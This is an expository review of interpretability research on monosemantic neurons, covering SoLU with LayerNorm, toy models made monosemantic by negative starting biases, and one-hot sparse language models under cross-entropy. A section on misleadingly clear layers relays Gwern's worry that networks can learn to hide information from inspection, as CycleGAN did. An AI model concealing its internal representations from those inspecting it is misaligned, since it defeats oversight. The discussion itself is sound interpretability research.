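To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, three of the paper's authors rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. At each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, they took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its baseline. The other 60 came from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

For each neuron, the rater typically saw 20 passages in which the neuron fired strongly, with the firing highlighted, and spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

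| Model | Share of neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| Baseline, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 64 layers | 42% |
| LayerNorm without SoLU, 16 layers | about halfway between baseline and SoLU |

The gain in the four smaller sizes is too large and too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, the gain is five neurons (25 against 20, in samples of 60), which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. If so, the baseline's share should also have fallen, but it hardly moved. They also say that something about depth or optimisation may weaken SoLU's effect at that size.

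At 16 layers, the model with LayerNorm but without SoLU seems to achieve about half of the improvement, so SoLU may not account for all of it. However, 60 neurons are too few for a precise estimate.

SoLU did help the researchers find things they had missed. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons there that assemble words from tokens or respond to one word in one language. For example, separate neurons responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. A neuron in a one-layer model fired on base64, a way of encoding data as text, and its output weights raised the probability of more base64. They also saw neurons split as models grew. For example, a single neuron for hexadecimal text was replaced by several for particular hexadecimal characters. This splitting is a reason to doubt that a larger model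 runs out of features to represent.

Raters saw only the passages where a neuron fired most strongly, so a neuron that responds to music at high activation and to twenty other things at low activation would pass. One of the three raters was less willing to overlook small activations and found a larger gap, of roughly 20% against 60%. But SoLU works by separating large activations from small ones, so a test restricted to large activations is likely to favour it. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that further experiments made them more pessimistic about the measure, and that they now think it is probably a poor guide for designing a monosemantic model. Their later work examines neurons across the full range of activation, and Anthropic has since moved away from architectural changes as the route to monosemantic neurons.

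### How LayerNorm can restore suppressed features

The raters looked at each neuron's activation after SoLU but before the extra LayerNorm. The rest of the network receives the LayerNorm's output, which can look quite different.

As an example, suppose a layer has eight neurons and represents two features. The first feature gives an input of 4 to neuron 1 and 0 to the others. The second gives an input of 2 to each of neurons 5 to 8 and 0 to the others. Both input vectors have length 4. The table shows what the two operations do to these vectors, leaving out the LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

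| Features present | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated feature only | 3.55 on neuron 1, 0 on the rest | 2.65 on neuron 1, −0.38 on the rest |
| Spread-out feature only | 0.44 on neurons 5–8, 0 on the rest | 1.00 on neurons 5–8, −1.00 on the rest |
| Both | 2.51 on neuron 1, 0.17 on neurons 5–8, 0 on the rest | 2.63 on neuron 1, −0.29 on neurons 5–8, −0.50 on the rest |

SoLU leaves the spread-out feature a quarter as long as the dedicated feature. If the spread-out feature is alone, its small values have a small standard deviation, and the LayerNorm enlarges them again by dividing by it. Both features then have the same length, √8 or 2.83, because a LayerNorm, before its learned adjustments, gives every vector of *n* activations the length √*n*.

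When both features are present, the dedicated one sets the standard deviation, so the LayerNorm no longer enlarges the small values. The difference between neurons 5–8 and the idle neurons falls from 2.00 to 0.21. A feature spread over many neurons therefore has a strong effect on later layers only when no dedicated feature is active. Elhage and colleagues suggest that their models have a first tier of features that align with neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present, and a second tier of features that cover many neurons and have a strong effect when the first tier is inactive.

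Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the denominator of the softmax, so LN(SoLU(**x**)) equals LN(**x** · exp(**x**)). The competition that the softmax sets up between neurons therefore changes the numbers a researcher sees between SoLU and the layer normalization, but not what the network computes. The exponential remains and still exaggerates the differences between large and small inputs, which may be why some features align with neurons anyway.

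Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this second tier in their trained models. They compared passages at many activation levels before and after the LayerNorm, and found that neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated things after it, especially at low activations. One of them then took a neuron that fires on "left" and "right", particularly when they describe body parts, and sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

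He did this informally, on a single neuron, and knew which passages came from which side of the LayerNorm. The test indicates only that the LayerNorm enlarges small, unrelated activations, as expected from the arithmetic above. Finding out whether later layers use those activations to predict the next token would require removing them and measuring the loss.

### Superposition or scale

Elhage and colleagues took the recovery as evidence for superposition itself. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and returned when LayerNorm made it possible again, so superposition had probably contributed to the ordinary models' performance. They describe this evidence as circumstantial, though perhaps the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity.

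LayerNorm might instead have helped by making the network easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it. SoLU's outputs are very small, especially in a wide layer, and small outputs can make a network hard to train. In principle, the next weight matrix could offset any constant shrinkage with larger weights, so this problem would affect what training finds, not what the network could represent. LayerNorm might have solved it without any features being in superposition.

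Something similar happened in a translation model. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced the ReLU in the feedforward layers with a plain softmax and trained the model to translate German to English. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and compared the variance of each feedforward layer's output with the variance of the signal that bypasses the layer.

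| Activation function | BLEU | Variance of output relative to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
| Softmax with LayerNorm | 34.21 | 0.34 |

As with SoLU, softmax lowered the score and LayerNorm restored it almost exactly. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the tiny variance of softmax's output, which lets the signal bypassing the layer overwhelm the layer's contribution. They don't mention superposition. They also found that the top 0.2% of neurons received more than 85% of the softmax's weight. This leaves most of the others with too little gradient to learn well, so softmax wastes some of the layer's capacity in this way too. In layers of 3,072 and 4,096 neurons, ReLU again outperformed softmax, even when softmax had LayerNorm.

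The parallel is inexact because a plain softmax lacks SoLU's multiplication by *x*, and Shen and colleagues placed their LayerNorm after the layer's second weight matrix. A LayerNorm there also amplifies faint signals one token at a time, so their experiment doesn't rule out that it recovered weakly represented features. The experiment still makes the scale explanation hard to dismiss.

Another complication is that an extra LayerNorm can improve ordinary models too. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added several normalising operations to GeLU language models, including a LayerNorm in the same place as the one in SoLU models. Removing only that LayerNorm from a 125-million-parameter model raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 15.88 to 16.14. The loss therefore rose by about 0.016 nats, equivalent to about 8% of model size at the rate in the SoLU paper.

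That figure comes from a small model trained on different data, but it is far below the 0.07 to 0.14 nats that SoLU alone seems to have added to the loss. LayerNorm's ordinary benefit therefore probably can't explain the whole recovery, though LayerNorm could do much more for a layer whose scale was badly wrong to begin with. The figure also casts doubt on the claim that the extra LayerNorm removed SoLU's entire performance penalty. The baseline in the SoLU paper had no extra LayerNorm, and adding one might have lowered its loss slightly. In that case, SoLU still raised the loss a little, perhaps by 0.01 to 0.02 nats, but the LayerNorm's benefit hid the increase.

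The most direct control would replace the LayerNorm with a single fixed multiplier per layer, large enough to give SoLU's outputs a normal average size. This would multiply every token's outputs by the same amount, so spread-out features would stay faint relative to dedicated ones. If the loss recovered, scale was the problem, but if it recovered only with a LayerNorm, rescaling each token separately must matter. That still wouldn't prove that the LayerNorm helps by amplifying spread-out features, because rescaling each token also helps dedicated neurons that have weakened one another. The experimenter could then set the small activations in a trained SoLU model to zero just before the LayerNorm. A large rise in loss would mean that the network depends on them, and the next step would be to check whether they encode features spread over many neurons.

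Elhage and colleagues report neither experiment. They trained the 16-layer model with a LayerNorm and no SoLU for the rating study, but they don't give its loss, which would at least have shown how much the LayerNorm helps by itself. Such controls could start with toy models, which take little compute. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* already includes SoLU among the six functions it compares.

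Superposition probably accounts for some of the recovery. The arithmetic shows how spread-out features could get through, and the "left/right" neuron behaved consistently with this. Superposition's share of the original 30–50% is unknown and could be small.

### Later SoLU models

Smaller SoLU models have since become common test beds for interpretability research, but none of this work seems to compare their loss with that of equivalent GeLU models. A few experiments provide indirect evidence about SoLU's effect on performance.

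Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model. They identified the weakest 10% of activations before the LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after the LayerNorm and measured the change in loss. If the LayerNorm were recovering important features, removing some of these values might have changed the loss substantially, but they found no group of activations with such an effect. They also looked for places where the MLP layer mattered to the prediction although no single neuron stood out. The LayerNorm did not enlarge activations there more than elsewhere.

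Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence for the idea but did not consider the question settled. They did the work quickly at a hackathon and warn that it may contain errors. Their plots compare individual activations with their effects on the loss, but a feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons might have almost no effect through any one of them. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against hidden features.

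A different test suggests that SoLU may still have a drawback that the loss doesn't show. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, a technique called stitching. They trained only a linear connection between the two halves and measured the combined model's loss. The models were small, with 9.4 million parameters in three layers or 13 million in four.

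Brown and colleagues found that feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that a GeLU model's representations contain more useful information. But SoLU also gave the lower loss in their baselines, which joined each model to itself, so the later layers of a SoLU model may just be easier to connect to. That would produce the same asymmetry even if both kinds of representation contained as much useful information as each other.

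The closest thing to a direct comparison of losses is a table on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, which covers about 30 activation functions in models of roughly 100 million parameters. The softmax entry reached 1.1491 bits per byte and GeLU 1.1453, a difference of about 0.01 nats per token at around four bytes per token. The post doesn't list SoLU by name, and each function had only one short run. GeLU also beat most of the other functions by a similar margin, so the table isn't enough to confirm or refute a penalty of 30–50%.

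### The risk of a misleadingly clear layer

A network that does part of its work in small activations is in one way harder to understand than an ordinary one. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the neurons before the LayerNorm might miss the hidden features and wrongly believe they understood the layer. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they couldn't before.

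The pseudonymous writer Gwern was more pessimistic, arguing that a model that only appears interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly isn't. He compared SoLU to CycleGAN, an image-translation system that learned to hide information about the original picture in its output, where people would not see it. In both cases, a designer restricted how the network could represent information, but the training loss still rewarded keeping that information. The network learned to get around the restriction, though nobody had trained it to deceive anyone.

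Gwern's second worry is that researchers keep the methods that make neurons readable with little harm to performance and discard those that do more harm. If superposition is valuable, this selection will tend to favour methods that leave it in place where the usual tests don't detect it. This is only a conjecture, and equal loss could also mean that a network never needed superposition. The worry still means that a claim of monosemanticity without worse performance needs stronger evidence, from tests that cover weak activations as well as strong ones and examine the values that the next layer receives.

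## Small models that became monosemantic at equal loss

In a small enough network, a researcher can check how every neuron responds to every feature, which nobody can do in a language model. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to test whether making neurons monosemantic has to raise the loss. In some of these networks, almost every feature had its own neuron, and they performed as well as polysemantic networks of the same size. However, these networks had more hidden neurons than features.

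### A network with a known list of features

The data have 512 independent features. Each is present with probability 1/64, so an input contains eight on average, and the strength of each present feature is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original values from these. The network has one hidden layer of *k* ReLU neurons with learned biases, followed by a linear output layer without biases. The loss is squared error.

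In Elhage and colleagues' main toy model, the network learned how to compress the features. Here, the features are already in superposition when they reach the network, and the experimenter can make the hidden layer as wide as desired.

To score neuron *i*, Jermyn and colleagues switch on one feature at a time at strength 1 and record the neuron's activation *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) for each feature *j*. The score is

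*r*ᵢ = maxⱼ *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ))),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. One that responds equally to two features scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues count a neuron as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999. If such a neuron has an activation of 1 for its main feature, its activations for the other 511 can add up to no more than about 0.001. The threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

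### Equal loss from different neurons

In the main experiment, *k* was 1,024 and the runs differed only in their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All ended at practically the same loss, though high learning rates perhaps did slightly better. At low learning rates, however, many neurons fired for most of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

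Most of the polysemantic neurons in the low-learning-rate runs were unnecessary at that width, since a network of the same size reached the same loss without them. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how the most polysemantic networks did the task.

They suspect that the solutions lie in separate basins, so training can't move between them without passing through a higher loss. Otherwise the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss levelled off, but in these runs it didn't. The number did keep rising when some features were much rarer than others, probably because the network was still learning rare features that hardly affect the loss.

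### Starting from a negative bias

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a negative bias lets the ReLU remove weak interference. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 1/8, so with eight other features present, the interference in a readout has a standard deviation of about √(8 × ⅓ × 1/64), or 0.2, where ⅓ is the average square of a feature's strength. In one trained network, each monosemantic neuron stayed at zero until its feature's strength reached about 0.4. When each feature appeared on only 1 in 256 inputs, there was less interference and the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

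This estimate also points to a weakness in the score, which tests one feature at a time. Combinations of other features would push the interference above 0.4 on roughly 2% of inputs, while the neuron's own feature is present on only 1.6%. A neuron could therefore score a perfect 1 and still fire about as often for chance combinations of other features as for its own, though usually more weakly.

To steer training, Jermyn and colleagues lowered all the starting biases by 1, so that no neuron fired at first. Neurons that never fire receive no gradient, so training would normally stall. To prevent this, the team applied weight decay only to the biases, slowly pulling them back toward zero until some neurons began to fire and learn. A neuron that has only just crossed its threshold fires on few inputs, which probably helps it specialise. The team switched the decay off for the second half of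 training so that the final network minimised the ordinary loss.

With this procedure, every learning rate tested led to a highly monosemantic network, and the loss was as low as before or slightly lower. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√*p* (−1/8 in the main setting), where *p* is the frequency of each feature.

At its best setting, an L1 penalty on the activations produced about as many monosemantic neurons as changing the starting bias did, with a similar or slightly higher loss. Too strong a penalty hurts performance because it changes what training minimises, whereas the starting bias only affects which minimum training finds.

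The method also worked with GeLU, but only for starting biases close to −1. With SoLU, the networks behaved so differently that Jermyn and colleagues stopped without clear results. In informal experiments with 26 other activation functions in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, superposition varied widely while the losses stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.001. Because that range spans a factor of ten, these results don't establish that superposition was removed without increasing the loss.

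### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to most features. There were 65 of them when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Their positive biases keep the ReLU from cutting off their activations, so together they act almost like a linear layer. For each feature, they add about 0.09 to 0.16 times the feature's strength to the output. A linear map that passes 64 dimensions and treats 512 features alike would be expected to average near 64/512, or 0.125.

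This small addition improves the estimates because a feature with a weak signal might still be present. The best guess for its value is therefore slightly above zero, but its dedicated neuron outputs exactly zero.

Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why there was always at least one more of these neurons than input dimensions. A likely reason is that the output layer has no biases, so the positive biases in the hidden layer would add an unwanted constant to the outputs unless their effects cancelled. The effects of 64 neurons with independent directions can't cancel, so a 65th neuron is needed. Jermyn and colleagues did find that the effects nearly cancelled.

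Widening the layer would not make this group monosemantic. Any neuron that stays in the linear range responds to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, and in a compressed input nearly all of them overlap. These neurons are polysemantic because of their function, even though the layer has spare neurons.

### What the wide layer costs

The network has 64 × *k* weights into the hidden layer and *k* × 512 weights out of it, or 576*k* in total. The table compares the loss with a negative starting bias to the loss with ordinary starting biases at the same width.

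| Hidden neurons | Weights | Loss with a negative starting bias |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36,864 | no visible difference |
| 256 | 147,456 | slightly higher |
| 512 | 294,912 | slightly higher |
| 1,024 | 589,824 | slightly lower |

Going from 64 to 1,024 neurons multiplies the number of weights by 16 and the arithmetic per input by about the same factor. Only part of this increase is attributable to monosemanticity, because the wider network also has a lower loss. The loss falls as the layer widens until there are about as many neurons as features, and then barely improves. A designer who cared only about the loss might stop near 512 neurons. Widening the layer to 1,024 to get monosemantic neurons would double the number of weights.

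The small penalty at 256 to 512 neurons fits the compression argument. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for a network having too few neurons.

The lack of a visible penalty at 16 to 128 neurons is more surprising, because the shortage of neurons is worst there. Squared error may be the reason, since a network trained on it can represent some features well and neglect the others with little added loss, as in the earlier experiment with 50 neurons and 100 inputs.

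Width also isn't enough by itself to make a model monosemantic. The low-learning-rate runs were largely polysemantic even with twice as many neurons as features, although *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, summarises the finding by saying that more neurons reduce polysemanticity but require more computation.

*Incidental polysemanticity* describes one way this can happen. Because a network starts with random weights, the same neuron may by chance respond most strongly to two features. In the post's toy model, an L1 penalty concentrates each feature on the neuron where it starts out strongest, so both features can end up on the same one. Among *n* features and *m* neurons, about *n*²/(2*m*) pairs of features collide, or 128 pairs for 512 features and 1,024 neurons. The two features can keep sharing a neuron if they use it with opposite signs, like *x*₁ and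 *x*₂ in the two-feature example. Avoiding nearly all collisions only by adding neurons would take about *n*² of them, or 262,144 for 512 features.

That number is probably too pessimistic for real data. Each training input in the post's model contains only one feature, so sharing a neuron never causes an error. One commenter predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply if features could occur together. The post also suggests a remedy that needs fewer resources than widening the network. It involves copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training in the hope that the copies specialise. Like the negative starting bias, this changes the course of training instead of the size of the network.

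Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed for the wide layer by removing connections at random before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same compute. This may be partly because connecting each neuron to a random subset of inputs increases interference. With 16 of the 64 inputs, a neuron must distinguish its feature from others in 16 dimensions, where random directions typically overlap by 1/4, compared with 1/8 in 64 dimensions.

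In preliminary follow-up runs, removing the smallest weights during training and letting others grow in their place worked much better than a fixed random pattern. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers also select their connections during training, and they benefit from extra width. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Building networks from many small experts is another way to have a large number of neurons while keeping computation manageable.

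### Frequent features and absolute values

The networks gradually became polysemantic again as features became more common. The change began when each feature was present in about 1 in 32 inputs, so that an average input contained 16 features. Jermyn and colleagues place the limit at a frequency of *d*/*N*, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of features. Here that is 1/8, which means an average input contains 64 features, as many as it has dimensions. At about twice that frequency, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

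The toy-models paper's limit on features per dimension helps explain this. It implies that exact recovery requires on the order of *Np* log(1/*p*) dimensions. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is 33 dimensions at a frequency of 1/64, 55 at 1/32 and 89 at 1/16. The input has only 64 dimensions, so above some frequency in this range the network can recover the features only approximately.

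This looks like the reverse of the result from Elhage and colleagues, whose five-neuron networks became polysemantic when features were rare. In their experiment, neurons were scarce, and rare features could share them with little harm to performance. Here neurons are plentiful, and rarity makes it possible to separate features that are already mixed in the input.

The network learned very rare features so slowly that the biases had mostly decayed first, which again left fewer monosemantic neurons. Slower decay helped but required longer training.

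Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of features that could be negative. In this task, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. But a negative starting bias no longer reliably produced monosemantic networks without a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases. They think the task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range too early. Monosemanticity can therefore require extra training steps as well as extra width.

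### How much carries over to real networks

A third task more closely resembles the work of a transformer's MLP layer, which reads from one compressed space and writes to another. The network received the same 64 numbers but had to output a different random compression of the features into 64 dimensions. With a negative starting bias, it again learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. Dedicated neurons can therefore form even when no single output corresponds to a feature.

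The networks were still unusually easy to check, because the experimenters could switch on each feature alone and so count the monosemantic neurons. In a trained network, the features are usually unknown, and Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have to estimate them from the activations or weights. A language model could in principle have a similarly monosemantic solution, but researchers could not use this score to identify it without a list of features.

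The number of features is a bigger obstacle. A layer of 1,024 neurons was wide enough because there were only 512 features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) broke the activations of a single 512-neuron layer in a small language model into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Giving each entry in the largest dictionary its own neuron would make the layer 256 times as wide, although a dictionary's size isn't a count of the layer's features. The number of neurons needed may also grow as the layer widens, since neurons split in the larger SoLU models.

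The result may also depend on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn, accept that monosemantic and polysemantic networks can reach the same loss under squared error. But they argue that cross-entropy generally favours polysemantic neurons, even in networks that can't use superposition.

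## Models allowed one active neuron at a time

A layer in superposition represents some features as patterns of activity across several neurons, which can't occur if only one neuron may be active on any input. Bricken and colleagues trained language models with increasing activation sparsity, up to this one-hot limit. At the limit, superposition disappeared, but many neurons still responded to unrelated things. The researchers had expected monosemantic neurons in exchange for much higher loss, and thought such models would be useful for research even if they were too expensive to deploy.

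### What the sparse models did

Bricken and colleagues describe these experiments in a few sentences and give no loss figures, so it is unknown how much the sparsity hurt performance. Brian Chen, who ran the experiments, and Chris Olah added some detail in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The team compares these informal notes to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

In a one-layer model trained to have sparse activations, Chen and Olah found a neuron that fired rarely and mainly in three cases: the "'s" in "it's", the slash in "and/", and the "of" in "many of" or "some of". No other neuron fired to tell these cases apart, yet the model made sensible predictions for each. It could because a transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which also carries information about the current token, so the neuron's meaning depended on what else was in the stream.

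To block this route, they trained another model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream. This severely limited the model's performance, though they again give no figure. Some neurons were still polysemantic when only one fired on each input. For example, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy". When it fired weakly, the model predicted words like "was" or "said", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy".

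Chen and Olah explain how a single number can represent several features. Suppose a neuron's activation *x* is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the output layer gives the corresponding tokens scores of *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8.

| Activation | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The correct token always has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of that token. The hypothetical neuron that outputs 1 for cats and 2 for cars relies on the same trick, but here a trained model uses it. Chen and Olah think this trick would be harder to work with than ordinary superposition.

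### Why cross-entropy rewards sharing

A neuron that can only be on or off may do better by responding to several features, even though it can't vary how strongly it fires. Bricken and colleagues show this with one such neuron and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Each input contains exactly one feature, which determines the next token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty on the quarter of inputs where A is present, and its loss there is zero. On the rest, the inactive neuron indicates only that A is absent, so the model gives each of the other three tokens a probability of ⅓ and has a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.

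If the neuron fires for A and B, the model has two tokens left to choose between whether the neuron is on or off, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, although there is no superposition.

With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or 1.39. The neuron reduces this by the amount of information in its on/off signal, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron for one rare feature is almost always off, so it passes very little information to the rest of the network.

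### A hundred features and ten neurons

Bricken and colleagues say that the problem extends to larger layers but don't work out a larger case. The following calculation, which is not theirs, assumes 100 equally likely features, one per input, and a layer in which exactly one neuron is active.

With ten neurons, each could respond to ten features. That would leave ten possible tokens for each input, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Alternatively, nine neurons could each respond to one feature and the tenth to the other 91. The loss would then be zero on 9% of inputs and ln 91 on the rest, which averages 0.91 ln 91, or 4.10. The table gives the same comparison for other widths, with the features shared as evenly as possible in the second column.

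| Neurons | Loss with shared neurons | Loss with single-feature neurons and a catch-all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.10 | 1.80 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 3.29 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 2.01 | 1.31 |
| 90 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 neurons, there is no penalty, and the best arrangement is one neuron per feature. With fewer, the penalty can be very large by the standards of language models, where a tenth of a nat matters. A layer of single-feature neurons and one catch-all neuron needs 45 neurons to match the loss of a layer with ten neurons that each represent several features.

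The one-hot rule is more restrictive on real text, where several features can occur at once. If an input can have any of ten topics and any of ten word types, a one-hot layer needs 100 neurons to distinguish all the combinations, while a layer with two active neurons needs only 20. A monosemantic one-hot model would thus run out of neurons long before a merely sparse one. Some combinations may still be useful enough to justify a neuron. Bricken and colleagues found many entries such as "the" in physics text in their dictionaries, and they suspect the model uses some of these combinations, since adding a general prediction for "the" to one for physics is less precise.

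### The same choice under squared error

Sharing a neuron between features does not always reduce squared error. Suppose the error of the model with four features is the squared difference between each token's predicted probability and the correct value (1 for the right token, 0 for the others), summed over the tokens. If the neuron fires only for A, the error is zero on a quarter of inputs and ⅔ on the others, for an average of ½. If it fires for A and B, the error is ½ on every input, so the two arrangements perform equally well.

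The tie breaks when one feature is more common than the others. In the table, again a separate calculation, A's frequency varies and B, C and D split the remainder equally.

| Frequency of A | Cross-entropy, A only | Cross-entropy, A and B | Squared error, A only | Squared error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
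| 50% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Squared error favours the dedicated neuron as soon as A is more common than the rest, while cross-entropy favours it only when A appears on more than 40% of inputs. So even cross-entropy sometimes favours monosemantic neurons, but only for features that are common relative to the number of neurons available, and most features of text are rare.

Enlarging an already large catch-all group raises the cross-entropy much more than the squared error. When *s* equally likely features share a neuron, the cross-entropy on those inputs is ln *s*, which grows without limit, while the squared error is 1 − 1/*s*, which stays below 1. Going from 10 features to 91 raises the cross-entropy from 2.30 to 4.51, but the squared error only from 0.90 to 0.99. Under squared error, a network that already confuses 10 features adds little loss by confusing 81 more, so it may as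 well group most features together and represent the few others perfectly.

The loss function also determined whether neurons shared features in the earlier toy network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that neurons shared features under all five error exponents tested above 2, which ranged from 2.5 to 8.

In Jermyn and colleagues' toy models, which used squared error, monosemantic networks did as well as polysemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this result was specific to the toy models' task. They also use squared error to train sparse autoencoders, which don't have to predict the next token.

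### Two features or one broad one

In the four-feature example, it seems strained to call the neuron monosemantic by treating "A or B" as its one feature. Pairing A with C or D instead would give exactly the same loss, so nothing about the data makes "A or B" a natural category.

If two features in real text lead to similar predictions, a neuron that fires for both adds little to the loss, so training with cross-entropy should favour grouping such features. The group may look like a sensible broad concept. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64 text, which a larger dictionary split into three: letters, digits, and base64 that encodes ASCII text. Most people would call a neuron that fires for all three monosemantic, although it is technically an "A or B or C" neuron.

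*Toy Models of Superposition* provisionally defines a feature as whatever a large enough network represents with its own neuron. That definition doesn't help much here. It makes A and B separate features, which seems right, but it would also make the base64 neuron polysemantic, because a larger network splits it.

An apparently arbitrary mixture can also be the natural unit for a computation. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*. It can do this well by approximating (*x* + *y*)² and (*x* − *y*)² and subtracting one from the other. A neuron in such a network may fire when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone testing *x* and *y* separately, even though the network has only two inputs to represent and no superposition.

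Many neurons that seem to mix two meanings of a word may be better described as detecting one broader feature, the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much the responding neurons overlap for one word used in two senses and for two words with the same sense. Across nine models and 407 ambiguous words, the overlap was consistently greater when the word form was shared than when the meaning was.

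A single broad feature can't explain the neuron that fires for both pronouns and the "m" of "diplomacy", because the model predicted completely different continuations for the two and so was using the neuron as two signals. A reasonable test of whether a neuron holds one broad feature for that network is whether later layers treat the cases that activate it alike. If they instead use its activation strength or the residual stream to separate the cases, the neuron is polysemantic in a sense that matters for interpreting the model.

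### Meanings hidden in combinations

Allowing a few active neurons instead of one relieves the shortage of units, but it also makes superposition possible again. In a comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post proposing language models built from many tiny, sparsely active experts, a reader warned that training sparse units on cross-entropy would move superposition into units that fire together. For example, the first unit alone could mean "dog", the second alone "cat", and both together "bird". Each unit's strongest examples might look fairly consistent, but neither unit could be understood without checking the other. Elhage and colleagues' five-neuron networks learned something similar at moderate sparsity, where two neurons formed a kind of binary code for three features.

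The example with 100 exclusive features shows the incentive. Ten neurons with exactly one active provide ten codes, for a loss of 2.30. If exactly two are active, there are 45 possible pairs and the loss can fall to 0.81. Fifteen neurons provide 105 pairs, enough for zero loss, with each neuron helping to represent about 13 features. Sparsity alone doesn't prevent this sharing, because every input still activates only two neurons.

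The commenter suggested that training stop pushing cross-entropy down once it reaches a chosen value, or that the sparse units be trained to match a fixed target, such as a larger model's predictions. Training to a fixed target doesn't reward going beyond it, but if there are too few units to reach the target, training still rewards combining them.

The post allows up to 12 active experts per layer on each token and proposes a test of whether units are monosemantic in codes with several active units. If they are, the rate at which two experts fire together should be close to the product of their individual rates. That test could wrongly flag monosemantic experts, because real features are correlated. Neurons for dogs and for barking would fire together more often than chance even if both were monosemantic. Switching off one unit of a pair and checking whether the other's effect changes to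 something unrelated would be more informative.

### Impossible or only expensive

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the architectural approach was "more fundamentally non-viable" and that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model. Their four-feature example shows only that cross-entropy can favour sharing neurons between features when neurons are scarce. By the same reasoning, giving each feature its own neuron carries no penalty once there are enough neurons to do so.

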